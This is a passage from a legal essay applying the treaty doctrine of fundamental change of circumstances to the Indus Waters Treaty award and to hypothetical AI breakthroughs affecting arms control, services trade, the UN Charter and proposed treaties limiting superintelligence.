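India's years of requests for talks are the strongest part of this defence, because the drafters of Article 62 wanted the plea to put pressure on a treaty partner that refuses to talk. But a refusal matters only if the state also meets the plea's other conditions, and it does not make population growth a radical transformation of obligations. Necessity would not help much either, since India would have to show how obeying limits on its power plants created a grave and imminent peril.

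The International Water Law Project (2025) replied that India's concerns had considerable political significance but were questionable legal grounds for suspending the treaty unilaterally. The arbitrators reached a similar conclusion fourteen months later.

An obvious weakness of the award is that only one side argued, because India chose not to send a lawyer. One can accept the result and still think that a competent lawyer for India would have made the arbitrators explain more, especially about climate change and dam design. But it is hard to see how that lawyer could have overcome the main obstacle, which was that India's obligations were the same as in 1960.

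### India's answer and the concrete at Ratle

India rejected the award the day it came out. Its foreign ministry said that the "so-called Court of Arbitration" had no jurisdiction over India's sovereign decisions and that the ruling would not affect its projects (Bhutta, *Hague court upends India's IWT move*, 2026). In May, the ministry had called any award by the tribunal "null and void" (Scroll, *Indus Waters Treaty*, 2026). Pakistan welcomed the decision and said it would seek a way to resume working under the treaty.

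The arbitrators had also issued interim orders about Ratle, a plant that India is building on the Chenab. The orders bar India from pouring concrete for the dam wall or the power intake above specified levels until 90 days after the neutral expert decides whether the design complies with the treaty. That decision is due around July 2027. India may keep building below those levels, although some reports described the orders as a halt to construction. India must also report any change to its construction schedule.

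The arbitrators refused two further requests from Pakistan, according to Nukta's *Hague court tells India to abide by Indus Waters Treaty* (2026). Pakistan had asked them to state that India was building at its own risk, and to order India to return to full compliance while they were still deciding on the treaty's status.

India was scheduled to finish most of the concrete work before the neutral expert ruled, and removing reinforced concrete afterwards would be extremely difficult and expensive. On the Danube, Slovakia's working dam at Čunovo limited what the International Court of Justice could sensibly order in 1997. The Ratle order is meant to prevent the same problem, but it works only if India obeys it.

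India had already begun to depart from the treaty in practice. In 2025 it started work to increase the storage capacity of two hydropower reservoirs in Kashmir, which Tabla's *Tribunal says India must uphold water sharing treaty* describes as a first tangible step outside the agreement. It has also invited bids for more hydropower on the Chenab. When the award was issued, India was withholding the river data that the treaty requires it to share.

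Pakistan has few ways to change this. Jamaat Ali Shah, its former Indus commissioner, told Bhutta that it could go to the United Nations, though that would take time. He thought the World Bank or the Asian Development Bank might pressure India if it sought loans for the dams, but India is paying for them itself. He also warned that India's continued defiance would push Pakistan towards war.

The award still has legal consequences. If Pakistan claims compensation for lost water, India cannot point to a valid suspension, and Pakistan has a stronger basis for countermeasures of its own. But a ruling cannot by itself restart data sharing or get the two commissioners to meet, as The Friday Times' *A Ruling Without Consequence* (2026) argues.

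*India rejects Hague ruling on Indus waters* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that India's rejection of the award has cast fresh doubt on the treaty's future. If Pakistan eventually agreed to new terms, India's case would closely resemble Russia's in 1870 and 1871, when Russia lost the argument about its method and then got a revised treaty. There was no sign of such an agreement by 10 October 2026, when Business Standard's *The river in between* (2026) reported that India's terms had not changed.

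## An AI breakthrough and treaties written without AI in mind

India cited better dam technology when it stopped performing the Indus Waters Treaty, and the arbitrators held that the new technology did not release India from the treaty. No international court has had to decide whether advances in AI could release a state from a treaty, and no government appears to have raised the question.

Lawyers have written very little about it either. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, quotes Article 62 and suggests that it might be satisfied if a state outside an agreement to limit AI gains a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. That suggestion concerns a future treaty on AI itself, and Finke does not test it against the five conditions. *Treaty-Following AI* predicts that AI agents will put pressure on many existing treaties, but it is mainly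 about how to build agents that refuse to break them. Samec Berghaus compares how more than twenty European legal systems treat private contracts after a radical change, and then discusses AI-driven automation. Private law is a limited guide to treaties, because some national courts can adjust a contract, whereas an international court may not rewrite a treaty.

Anyone applying Article 62 to existing treaties therefore has to reason from the decided cases. Three hypothetical disputes illustrate the results. They concern a limit on nuclear arms, a trade agreement on services, and the ban on the use of force in the United Nations Charter.

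### Power, mechanism and cost

An AI breakthrough might make one party to a treaty much stronger than another. It might stop the treaty's mechanism from working, because a technical fact that the terms depend on is no longer true. Or it might leave the terms workable but make them far more burdensome for one party to keep.

A shift in power is the weakest basis for the plea. Power is always shifting, and governments sign treaties partly to secure commitments that will outlast the current balance. If becoming stronger released a state from its promises, its partners would have had little reason to want them. A state that has fallen behind has a more sympathetic case, but it must still show that the old balance was an essential basis of both sides' consent and that its own obligations are now different. Lauterpacht objected in 1933 to treating every change in power as a change of circumstances.

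*International Law Does Not Compute* separates the direct effects of new technology on law, such as making new behaviour possible, from indirect effects, such as shifting incentives. A change in relative power mostly affects incentives, making the stronger state less willing to meet its treaty obligations without changing the obligations themselves.

The argument is stronger if the parties wrote the balance of power into the treaty. Few treaties identify a rival as plainly as the 1948 friendship treaty between Finland and the Soviet Union, which named Germany as a possible aggressor. After Germany unified and tensions in Europe eased, Finland's president declared the reference obsolete. Kulaga reports that some commentators count this as a use of Article 62.

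A state has the strongest basis for invoking a fundamental change of circumstances when the change stops the treaty's mechanism from working, because it then affects what the treaty's terms do. A clear example is the loss of an island from which two states measured their sea boundary.

Heche (2014), in *Les conditions d'application de la clausula rebus sic stantibus*, finds that a "radical" change can mean anything from performance that has become empty to an imbalance between what the two sides give each other. If an AI breakthrough defeats a treaty's mechanism, the change belongs near the first end, because the state can still do what it promised but doing so no longer achieves anything. Higher cost belongs near the other end. Courts have been reluctant to accept that kind of change as radical, and Hungary's complaint about falling profits failed.

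A state cannot always escape a treaty by showing that performance has become pointless. The Danube treaty survived even though there was no longer any point in building the missing dam. If an AI breakthrough stops a treaty's mechanism from working, a state that wants to leave must therefore also show that the parties cannot repair the mechanism within the treaty.

States made claims about cost before the modern rule existed. According to the International Law Commission, the French Chamber of Deputies invoked *rebus sic stantibus* in December 1932 against France's 1926 agreement to repay its war debts to the United States. The Depression had made paying much harder, but France still owed the same debt, so the claim would probably have failed under Article 62.

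### Hypothetical: a nuclear treaty and visible submarines

Suppose two nuclear powers signed an arms treaty in 1995. Each may have 1,000 warheads and must keep at least 700 of them on submarines. Neither may build mobile missile launchers on land. The preamble describes the parties' submarines as a secure deterrent. Then the AI-leading state uses AI to combine faint signals from thousands of sensors and can follow nearly all of the other state's submarines.

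Most real arms treaties have an exit clause, and a government would normally use it. This treaty has none, so the exposed state must rely on Article 62.

The premise about submarines is realistic. *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos* (2026), a physics paper that does not depend on AI, calls missile submarines the backbone of nuclear deterrence because they assure a state that it can retaliate. A submarine is usually close to defenceless once an enemy has found it.

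| Condition | The exposed state's best argument | The leading state's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| A circumstance that existed at signature | In 1995 neither navy could reliably find the other's submarines | Concealment was always a matter of degree |
| A fundamental change | The weapons meant to survive a first strike no longer would | The exposed state can alter its patrols and build quieter submarines |
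| Unforeseen by the parties | Nobody expected machines to find a submarine in such faint signals | Both navies were trying to find submarines in 1995 and expected to improve |
| An essential basis of consent | The preamble and the rule on 700 warheads show that both sides relied on concealment | Both sides relied on equal numbers |
| Radical transformation of obligations | A duty to hide warheads has become a duty to expose them | The duty was to keep 700 warheads at sea, and it still is |

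The exposed state could probably meet the first two conditions if it could prove the facts, but the third is harder to meet. The physics paper lists proposals to detect submarines by their sound, heat, chemical traces and electromagnetic signals, and by the neutrinos their reactors emit. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government, studied the neutrino method during the Cold War and reached a fairly negative conclusion.

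That history shows that experts had considered detection, which might be enough to defeat the exposed state's claim under a foreseeability test. But it also suggests that the negotiators of 1995 had been told not to expect a breakthrough. Kolb reads the rule as barring a claim only if the parties actually foresaw the change, and on that reading the exposed state has a good case.

The preamble creates a further difficulty. Kulaga sees a tension between two conditions in Article 62. To show that the old circumstance was essential, a state needs a visible link between it and the treaty's purpose. But if the parties made that link too explicit, they may appear to have thought about losing the circumstance. The leading state would argue that nobody calls a deterrent "secure" without having considered how it might become insecure. That argument seems unconvincing, because people often rely on a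 fact without planning for its end. Unless Article 62 allows for such reliance, a state could hardly ever meet both conditions.

The outcome then depends on whether the obligations have changed, which has to be judged separately for each of the treaty's terms. The limit of 1,000 warheads has become more dangerous to obey, because a small force is easier to destroy once the other side can find it. But the limit itself has not changed, and Iceland and Hungary both lost on that point.

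The duty to keep 700 warheads at sea, by contrast, arguably now has the opposite effect from the one both parties intended. In 1995 the exposed state promised to put most of its weapons where they would be safe, but keeping that promise now means leaving them where its rival can destroy them. A change in technology is unlikely to come much closer to radically transforming a duty without altering the treaty's wording.

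The exposed state could therefore try to suspend only the rule on submarines. Article 44 allows this if the rule is separable and was not essential to the other side's consent. The leading state might answer that it accepted 1,000 warheads only because most would be at sea, perhaps because it feared a surprise attack from land-based missiles more. If it could prove that, the exposed state would have to plead against the whole treaty.

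The case could depend on the ban on mobile launchers. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) doubts that credible modifications exist to protect present deterrents against weaknesses that AI might find. Construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031, and the class is meant to serve until late in the century. An adversary using AI might find new weaknesses much faster than a navy could redesign one. But the paper also mentions many other options that the United States developed, chose not to deploy, and could use without the same weaknesses.

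The leading state can tell its partner to build such a substitute if the treaty allows it. If the treaty bans it, the exposed state can repair its position only by breaking the treaty or getting the leading state's consent. The plea would be considerably stronger if the leading state refused to amend the ban.

The exposed state would also have to prove that its submarines can be detected. The leading state would keep its methods secret and might not admit that it has the capability. Making the case would also reveal to every other rival that the exposed state's deterrent no longer worked. Some governments would prefer to cheat quietly, or to negotiate without giving the real reason, so the best AI-based plea under Article 62 might never be made.

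### Broken ciphers and failing inspections

In a smaller case, an AI system could defeat a treaty's verification mechanism by breaking its cryptography. Suppose a missile treaty from 2005 relies on sealed sensors in each side's factories, which digitally sign every reading to show the other side that it is genuine. An AI system then finds a mathematical weakness in the signature algorithm that lets a factory's owner forge signatures. The parties still exchange readings, but they learn nothing from them because they can't tell genuine readings from false ones.

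A state could plausibly argue that reliable readings were an essential basis of consent, because neither side would have given up missiles on trust. It could also argue that the exchange of readings has become empty, which fits the strict end of Heche's range. The duty not to build missiles has not changed, but a state must now comply without knowing whether its partner does.

The best reply is that the parties can replace the cipher, so the damage is repairable, like the environmental problems on the Danube. The change also looks foreseen, at least in general terms. Engineers have long expected to replace ciphers from time to time, and governments have already adopted newer standards because they feared that quantum computers would break the old algorithms.

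Even if a court accepted the plea, it would probably allow suspension only until the parties had installed new sensors. A state would have a much stronger case for a longer suspension or termination if the treaty prescribed one algorithm and the other side refused to replace it. News of a weakness in a widely used algorithm would prove little by itself, because the state would have to show that the treaty's sensors relied on that algorithm.

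Other mechanisms may fail more gradually. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models a contest between technologies that help a state hide a nuclear weapons programme and technologies that help inspectors find one. Its scenarios range from "Limited AI", in which progress in concealment levels off, to "Transformative AI", in which rapid progress removes important obstacles to building a bomb. In the model, uncertainty about what inspectors can detect grows when concealment improves quickly and detection improves in steps.

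A government might argue that it gave up nuclear weapons only because inspectors could catch a neighbour that cheated. This is a serious argument that effective inspections were an essential basis of its consent. But uncertainty in a simulation is weak proof that inspections have failed, and inspectors can use AI too. To invoke a fundamental change of circumstances, a state must show that something has already changed. A state that can show only a growing risk has the same problem Hungary had when it predicted environmental damage.

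### Hypothetical: services trade after the workers are replaced

Suppose a rich state and a poorer one made a trade agreement in 2005. The rich state let the poorer state's bookkeepers, translators and call-centre firms serve its customers without limit, and promised their staff 20,000 work visas a year. In return the poorer state cut its tariffs on machinery and agreed to protect the rich state's patents. Twenty years later, AI systems owned by the rich state's companies do most of this work, and hardly anyone applies for the visas.

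The poorer state, which wants to restore its tariffs, can easily point to a circumstance that existed in 2005, when office work needed large numbers of people. The change is clearly fundamental to its economy. It can also say that the negotiators did not foresee software that could translate a contract or calm an angry customer. The rich state would reply that machines had been replacing clerks for decades. A court could decide either way on whether the change was foreseen, depending on how generally it described the change.

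The poorer state can argue that work for its people was an essential basis of consent. It opened its market to machinery in exchange for that work, and the visa quota shows that both governments understood this. The rich state would answer that access to its market was the poorer state's motive, and that the agreement's purpose was freer trade in general. Iceland lost a similar argument about Britain's recognition of its fishing zone.

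The plea would most likely fail on the last condition. The poorer state still has to charge a low tariff and protect patents, as it promised, but the value of the promise it received has changed. The state could rely on the wider end of Heche's range, where an imbalance between the two sides' performances is enough. It could also quote the European court's remark in the Yugoslav case that there was "no point" in continuing trade preferences. But that court was looking only for obvious mistakes by its own side's government. An international court would be more likely to follow the Hungarian case, in which lower profits left the obligations unchanged.

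A different importing state might have a slightly better argument. Suppose it promised to admit a partner's accounting services without limit when a shortage of accountants kept imports low, and an AI company in the partner state can now serve the entire market within a week. The importing state might argue that the extent of its obligation has radically increased.

The reply is that "without limit" should be read literally, because governments that want a ceiling can write one and cheaper services are a normal result of opening a market. A state would also need to explain why it had not used the remedies in the agreement. Under the General Agreement on Trade in Services, the main worldwide treaty in this field, a member may withdraw a commitment after three years if it negotiates compensation with the members affected.

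Ali makes the closest published argument to a plea of this kind in his IISD article on the Energy Charter Treaty. He treats a heavy enough burden on climate policy as sufficient. A government facing mass unemployment would find that reading attractive, but the reading would turn Article 62 into a general remedy for bad bargains, which the drafters tried hard to avoid.

### Hypothetical: the Charter's ban on force

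Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits members from threatening or using force against other states. Suppose the state leading in AI announces that this rule no longer binds it. It plans to destroy a rival's data centres before the rival catches up, and argues that AI has removed the conditions under which states accepted the ban.

The leading state's best argument starts from self-defence, which the UN Charter permits when an armed attack occurs. The governments of 1945 assumed that a state could be attacked and still be able to respond. An attack planned and carried out by advanced AI might disable a country's forces in minutes. The leading state would argue that the ability to respond was an essential basis of its consent to the Charter, and that a duty to wait for an attack now means accepting defeat.

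The history of the UN Charter suggests that an unforeseen technology would not end its ban on the use of force. Governments signed the Charter on 26 June 1945, less than three weeks before the first test of an atomic bomb, and most of them knew nothing about the bomb. Nuclear weapons soon made it possible to destroy a country within hours, which was as strong a reason as any new technology could give for ending the ban. Yet the nuclear powers continued to accept that the ban bound them, even when they disputed what it covered.

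The plea also fails to meet the conditions for a fundamental change of circumstances. States agreed to the ban after two world wars because they wanted to restrain strong states, so one state's growing strength can hardly have removed the basis of their consent. The obligation not to attack also stays the same, even if AI makes it more tempting to attack first.

Finke notes that the UN Charter has no termination clause, although the conference that drafted it accepted that a member might withdraw in exceptional circumstances. A state that withdrew would still be subject to the ban on the use of force under customary international law. Under Article 43 of the Vienna Convention, ending or leaving a treaty does not release a state from any duty in it that binds the state independently of the treaty. The Convention's preamble also affirms that custom continues to govern whatever the Convention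 does not regulate.

The International Court of Justice applied this idea in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States for supporting an armed rebellion. The United States had accepted the Court's jurisdiction with a reservation that kept the Court from applying the UN Charter. The judges applied the ban on force as customary law instead, and ruled against the United States.

Lawyers also generally regard at least the core of the ban, the prohibition of aggression, as a peremptory norm. The International Law Commission described such norms as rules that states may not depart from even by agreement. If two governments cannot set a rule aside together, one of them probably cannot do so by declaring that circumstances have changed.

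Custom would do much less to preserve the other two hypothetical treaties. In the Nicaragua case, the judges found no rule limiting how many weapons a state may have, apart from limits it has accepted. They also held that a state need not continue particular trade relations unless a treaty or other specific obligation requires it. A state that validly ended the submarine treaty could therefore build more warheads, though it still could not use them to attack anyone. A state that validly ended the services agreement could raise its tariffs.

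### What the treaty's date changes

The condition that the change was unforeseen is usually easier to meet for an older treaty. Nobody who negotiated the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 was thinking about large language models, but this also means that the absence of such models was not a reason anyone agreed to it. A state therefore has to identify something narrower that the parties did rely on, such as the difficulty of finding a submarine or the number of people needed to do a job, and not just the fact that the world once had no advanced AI.

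Recent treaties pose the opposite problem, because a government that signs one today may well rely on an explicit assumption about AI but will struggle to call progress in AI unforeseen. China published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries including the United States and China signed a declaration warning that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. A court could easily find that these governments expected powerful AI.

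Governments that predicted powerful AI in 2023 might still be surprised by a particular capability, such as finding a certain class of submarine. On Kolb's test, a party resisting the plea would need evidence that the negotiators expected something close to what happened. On a looser test, the public warnings might be enough to defeat the plea. The plea is therefore probably most promising for treaties that depend on a specific technical fact and date from the decades before governments took advanced AI seriously. The year of signature may not settle the matter, since Russia let its plutonium agreement enter into force years after NATO had expanded.

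Clauses about technological progress can weaken a plea of fundamental change of circumstances, even in very old treaties. The five powers that limited their navies at Washington in 1922 agreed to hold a conference after eight years to consider changes that "technical and scientific developments" might require. The International Law Commission cited this provision as an example of a treaty's own version of the changed-circumstances rule. An article published by the International Atomic Energy Agency explains that negotiators use review and revision clauses because technology can upset the parties' original expectations.

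Such a clause suggests that the parties foresaw technical change in general and chose a way to deal with it. A state would normally have to try that way first. But a conference held every eight years is a poor remedy for a change that happens within weeks, and a clause that only requires the parties to meet does not oblige them to agree.

Many old treaties have also remained workable without amendment as technology changed. *Treaty Stasis* (Israel, 2014), which draws on its author's work as a US State Department lawyer, describes how this happened in outer space. The basic space treaties established general principles on matters such as ownership and liability. When satellites began to photograph other countries in detail, governments did not reopen those treaties, and the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted non-binding principles instead. Negotiators can also put technical lists that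 need frequent revision, such as those of endangered species or pollutants, in annexes that the parties update separately.

Israel's account supports the usual reply to a plea based on technology, that the parties should keep the treaty and adapt it. But he adds that governments can adapt a framework informally only by filling its gaps, not by contradicting its rules. The submarine treaty has fixed numbers and a flat ban, so a declaration of principles would not help the exposed state.

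### A change the state made itself

The AI-leading state could probably rely on a breakthrough that it brought about. Article 62 bars a state from invoking a change it caused only if the change resulted from that state's breach of an obligation to a treaty partner, and developing AI is not in itself such a breach.

Kulaga states the rule more broadly, writing that the party invoking the doctrine must not have caused the change. He is discussing governments that change their own policies, and he cites the exclusion for breach as support. As a general rule, his statement goes further than the text. The International Law Commission explained the exclusion as an application of the principle that nobody may profit from their own wrong, and lawful research is not a wrong.

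Kulaga does suggest a response for the other side. The relevant obligations include the duty to perform the treaty in good faith. If the leading state had built its detection system to make the submarine treaty unworkable, its partner could argue that this was bad faith and therefore a breach. The partner might also show that the leading state trained the system on data stolen from the partner's shipyards, or that it broke a promise not to interfere with the partner's patrols. Without such evidence, the exclusion would probably not apply, and it is even harder to apply if a private company made the breakthrough for commercial reasons.

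France made a similar argument in 1966. President Charles de Gaulle told President Lyndon Johnson that France was leaving NATO's integrated military command, citing, among other changes since 1949, the "evolution of her own situation and her own forces". France had tested its first nuclear weapon in 1960, so its argument rested partly on strength it had built itself. It then announced the end of five bilateral agreements on military facilities and communications, saying they no longer suited present conditions. Kulaga treats the episode as an example of a state judging its own vital interests. Allied forces left the following year, as France wanted, but no court examined its argument.

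The leading state's difficulty is that its breakthrough rarely makes its obligations more burdensome. It can still hide its submarines, and it sells more services. It may find the old limits frustrating because it could now do much more without them. India had a similar complaint about the Indus treaty. Ajay Bisaria, a former Indian envoy to Pakistan, told DW that India's requests to renegotiate had cited new dam-building technology. Such frustration is a reason to renegotiate, but it does not show that the state's obligations have changed.

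### The plea against the leading state

A state that has fallen behind generally has the stronger case, because it did not cause the change and can argue that the treaty has become dangerous or useless to it. In the submarine example, only the exposed state can claim that its duty to keep warheads at sea now defeats the purpose of putting them there.

The exposed state can also use the plea as the drafters intended, to press an unwilling partner to compromise. A written notice under Article 65 could add pressure even if the plea would fail in court. The state could propose to amend the ban on mobile launchers, offer to keep the limit of 1,000 warheads, and record every refusal.

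The weaker state may not want to terminate a bilateral treaty, even if it has the legal right to, because termination would also release its rival. The leading state could then build as many warheads as it liked, with better AI to guide them. The weaker state would usually do better to suspend one clause, if that clause can be separated from the rest of the treaty, or to threaten termination without carrying it out. In a treaty with many parties, it could withdraw alone and leave the leading state bound towards the rest, but it would lose its own right to hold that state to the limits.

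The leading state could reject the plea and claim that nothing important had changed. That claim would be awkward if the state had told its own parliament and investors that its AI had transformed warfare. A court might use such statements as evidence, much as the Indus arbitrators used the public statements of Indian officials.

### A lead of seven months

Finke assumes that American AI models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, citing an estimate from earlier in 2026. Any advantage from such a lead may be short-lived. If another party objects to a plea, the Vienna Convention's procedure can take more than a year just to reach conciliation, and a rival seven months behind could catch up by then.

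Article 62 contains no express rule that a temporary change allows only suspension. But under the neighbouring Article 61, reprinted in East Germany's official gazette (*Gesetzblatt GBl DDR Teil 2 1987 Seite 100*), a state may use a temporary impossibility of performance only to suspend a treaty. It would be odd if a temporary change that left performance possible had a greater effect than one that made it impossible. A court could reach the same result more simply by holding that a change likely to disappear within a year is not fundamental.

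The Netherlands gave a good example of a limited response in 1982, when it suspended its aid treaty with Suriname, its former colony, after the country's military rulers murdered fifteen opponents. It cited a fundamental change of circumstances and offered to resume payments if Suriname guaranteed human rights and the rule of law. A state that cited another country's lead in AI as such a change could similarly suspend a treaty limit until the gap closed. But it would have to define the gap, and the two sides would almost certainly measure it differently.

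One reason a short lead might justify more than suspending a treaty is that the leading state might use its AI to speed up its AI research, so that a seven-month lead grows to several years. A court would want evidence that this was happening, and a forecast would probably not be enough.

The other reason is that a temporary lead can have permanent effects. If AI makes submarines visible, they stay visible after the second state builds the same system. Both fleets are then exposed, and the treaty's premise no longer holds for either party. The length of the lead therefore matters a great deal to a plea based on relative power, but much less to a plea that AI has defeated a mechanism the treaty relied on. In the latter case, the two governments would have the same problem and might agree to replace the treaty.

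## An AI breakthrough and a treaty that limits AI

Negotiators of a treaty about AI will have thought about progress in AI, so any later breakthrough will be hard to call unforeseen. Governments have not yet agreed on a treaty that limits how capable AI may become, but two texts show what a plea of changed circumstances would have to overcome. One is a human rights convention that many states have signed, and the other is a detailed draft treaty by a research institute that wants to prevent superintelligence.

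### A convention any party can leave

In September 2024 the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature. The convention requires parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

Under Article 35, any party may denounce the treaty "at any time" by notifying the organisation's Secretary General, and need not give a reason. The denunciation takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed, so a notice that arrives on 10 March takes effect on 1 July. A state that pleads changed circumstances under the Vienna Convention must normally wait at least three months too. The plea could therefore save the state a few weeks at most, and the state would have to prove all five conditions.

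An AI-leading state would also find little in the convention to escape. It excludes national defence, does not require parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security, and mostly excludes research on systems not yet available for use.

The convention was not yet in force in late October 2026. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan but not China. Only the European Union had ratified it, in May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states. Until the convention is in force, a signatory that changes its mind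 can decline to ratify.

### Article XV of the superintelligence draft

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, published a much stricter text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They accept that governments currently lack the political will to adopt the draft, but its fifteen articles are in treaty language, so a lawyer can test them against Article 62.

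The draft's main limits are on training, the process that produces an AI model. It bans training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs need none. Parties must also put any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility.

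Article XV gives the draft agreement unlimited duration. A party may withdraw if it judges that "extraordinary events" connected with the agreement's subject have put its supreme interests in jeopardy. This wording comes from arms treaties such as the ABM Treaty. Unlike the ABM Treaty, the draft does not require the withdrawing state to name the events, but it makes leaving much more burdensome.

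A withdrawing state must give twelve months' notice. During that time it must help the other parties certify that it "will be unable to develop, train, post-train, or deploy dangerous AI systems" after it leaves. It must hand over its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues write that these duties go further than the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties. They wanted barriers to leaving because one state's exit could start a race.

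| | Council of Europe convention | Superintelligence draft | Article 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | None needed | Extraordinary events that jeopardise supreme interests | A change that meets all five conditions |
| Who decides | The state that leaves | The state that leaves | The state makes a claim, which the others may dispute |
| Shortest wait | Three to four months | Twelve months | Normally three months under the Vienna Convention; consultation under custom |
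| Duties before leaving | None | Give up or disable large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment | None specified |

A party to the draft would therefore have a reason to plead changed circumstances rather than withdraw, because it might leave sooner and keep its chips. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, a state that validly leaves a treaty has no further duty to perform it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. The duty to surrender chips applies during the twelve months after a notice under Article XV of the draft. A state with a good plea under Article 62 of the Convention could argue that it had never given such a notice.

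The other parties would answer that Article XV does provide otherwise, and they would probably win. If a state could keep its chips by relying on a different rule, the clause would fail in its main purpose. The draft's wording about extraordinary events also already covers most of what the state would argue.

The outcome is less clear if a state gives notice under Article XV, waits twelve months and refuses to hand over its chips. The mine ban expressly delays a withdrawal during war, but the draft does not expressly delay one until the state has handed over its chips. The state would have broken the agreement, but it could argue that it was no longer a party.

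Under the draft, a state that has left also "remains subject to Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI facilities. This clause could not make an attack lawful by itself. Under Article 103 of the United Nations Charter, Charter obligations prevail over those in any other treaty, and the Charter's ban on force protects states inside and outside the agreement.

### The breakthrough the parties expected

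Suppose a laboratory in a member state discovers how to build superintelligence, and its government announces that this discovery releases it from the agreement. The plea fails almost immediately because the parties foresaw this change. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the text that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, bans activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence). The stated reason is uncertainty about when further progress would produce ASI.

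Even Kolb's test would not help the government, because it requires proof that the parties actually foresaw the change, and the treaty contains that proof. It would help little to describe the change narrowly, by saying that everyone expected superintelligence to come from huge language models and that the government's laboratory used something else. The draft defines AI broadly enough to cover other methods, and it restricts research into them.

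The government would also struggle to show that its obligations had changed. It promised not to build superintelligence, and that promise only becomes difficult to keep when someone knows how to build it.

If one party made the breakthrough by secretly exceeding the limits, material breach would give the others a better ground than fundamental change of circumstances. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, when one party's material breach radically changes every party's position, any other party may suspend the treaty for itself. This applies even if the parties foresaw the breach.

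A breakthrough by a state outside the agreement is a harder case, because an outsider cannot breach the agreement. Finke suggests that this case might satisfy Article 62. Finke's July 2026 study assumes an agreement between China and the members of NATO, with some weaker states outside it. In its main example, an outsider obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and begins to build a data centre.

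Finke uses the same example to recommend a withdrawal clause for extraordinary events with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a data centre for the most advanced AI had taken about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. But if governments chose the notice period for this reason, their choice would be good evidence that they had foreseen an outsider catching up. The clause would let them withdraw, but it would also make a plea under Article 62 based on the same event much weaker.

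The MIRI draft has a similar effect. It lets parties act against non-parties that try to build superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues name countries outside the agreement as one of the main threats to it.

The plea would be stronger under an agreement whose members believed that no outsider could compete. Finke would leave the withdrawal clause out of such an agreement. A member surprised by a new rival could then argue that the absence of rivals was an essential basis of the members' consent. That argument would be good if the members had limited AI to keep their relative positions. It would be weaker if they had done so because they thought superintelligence could kill everyone, since a second state trying to build it adds to that danger.

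### A new method below the threshold

A change in training methods is a harder case. The draft's limits work only if dangerous AI needs a lot of computing power. Suppose that when the states sign, experts believe training a dangerous model takes at least 10^25 operations, ten times the largest permitted run. Three years later, researchers publish a method that can train such a model with only 10^21.

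That is a 10,000-fold improvement. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms have cut the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. Three years at that rate would give a 27-fold improvement. The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, gave about a 7-fold improvement on its own.

A run of 10^21 operations is a thousandth of the size the draft bans and a tenth of the size that needs approval. On the draft's assumptions about chip speed, the largest cluster allowed outside monitored facilities would take two years to reach 10^24 operations, but only about 17 hours to reach 10^21. A single H100 chip would reach 10^21 in about twelve days.

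A party could make a strong argument that an essential basis of its consent was that dangerous AI required a data centre inspectors could find. Scher and colleagues themselves explain that verification is practical because frontier AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and they admit that new methods could make the agreement less effective.

The party must also show that the change was unforeseen, and the same passages make that harder. The notes to the draft explain that the limit is low partly to leave "a buffer against algorithmic progress". They also warn that a large jump could come with little warning, and that methods other than deep learning might need far less computing power. If governments adopted the text with these notes, a tribunal would probably find that they had foreseen the change. If they adopted only the articles and never discussed the notes, the party could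 say that the predictions were a think tank's and not the governments' own. It could also say that nobody expected a factor of 10,000, although the judges in Hungary's case accepted a very general description of what the parties had foreseen.

The draft's procedure for changing the limits matters more. Under Article III, the head of the agreement's technical body may immediately lower the training thresholds if waiting would create a security risk. The same power covers the size of unmonitored clusters and the boundaries of restricted research. An emergency change lasts thirty days, after which it needs approval from the Executive Council. The Council's initial members are the United States and China, and either can veto the change.

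If both parties approve the new thresholds, they have updated the agreement, much as the Danube treaty allowed its parties to take new environmental knowledge into account. A party could then hardly argue that the old threshold was useless, because a procedure that party had accepted would already have replaced it.

The state might instead complain about the new obligations. Under the draft, a run of 10^24 operations would take two years on the 16 chips allowed without monitoring. To make a run of 10^21 operations take as long, the parties would have to cut that limit to about a sixtieth of one chip. MIRI's *Summary* says an H100 chip has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so ordinary computers would be well over the new limit. A state that had agreed to register its data centres would then have to monitor the computers in its citizens' homes. That looks like a radical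 transformation of its obligations, and Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible or morally desirable.

The United States and China could not easily use this argument, because neither would be bound for more than thirty days by a change it had not approved. Other parties have a better case because they have no vote, although they accepted the procedure when they joined. They could reply that they agreed to let the Council adjust a number, and that searching homes goes far beyond that. The draft requires a formal amendment for "fundamental revisions", but the Council can also adopt amendments by itself.

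Under the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* version, a council of fifteen states could lower the thresholds by majority vote. The United States or China could be outvoted, which would put either in the same position as the smaller parties under the later draft.

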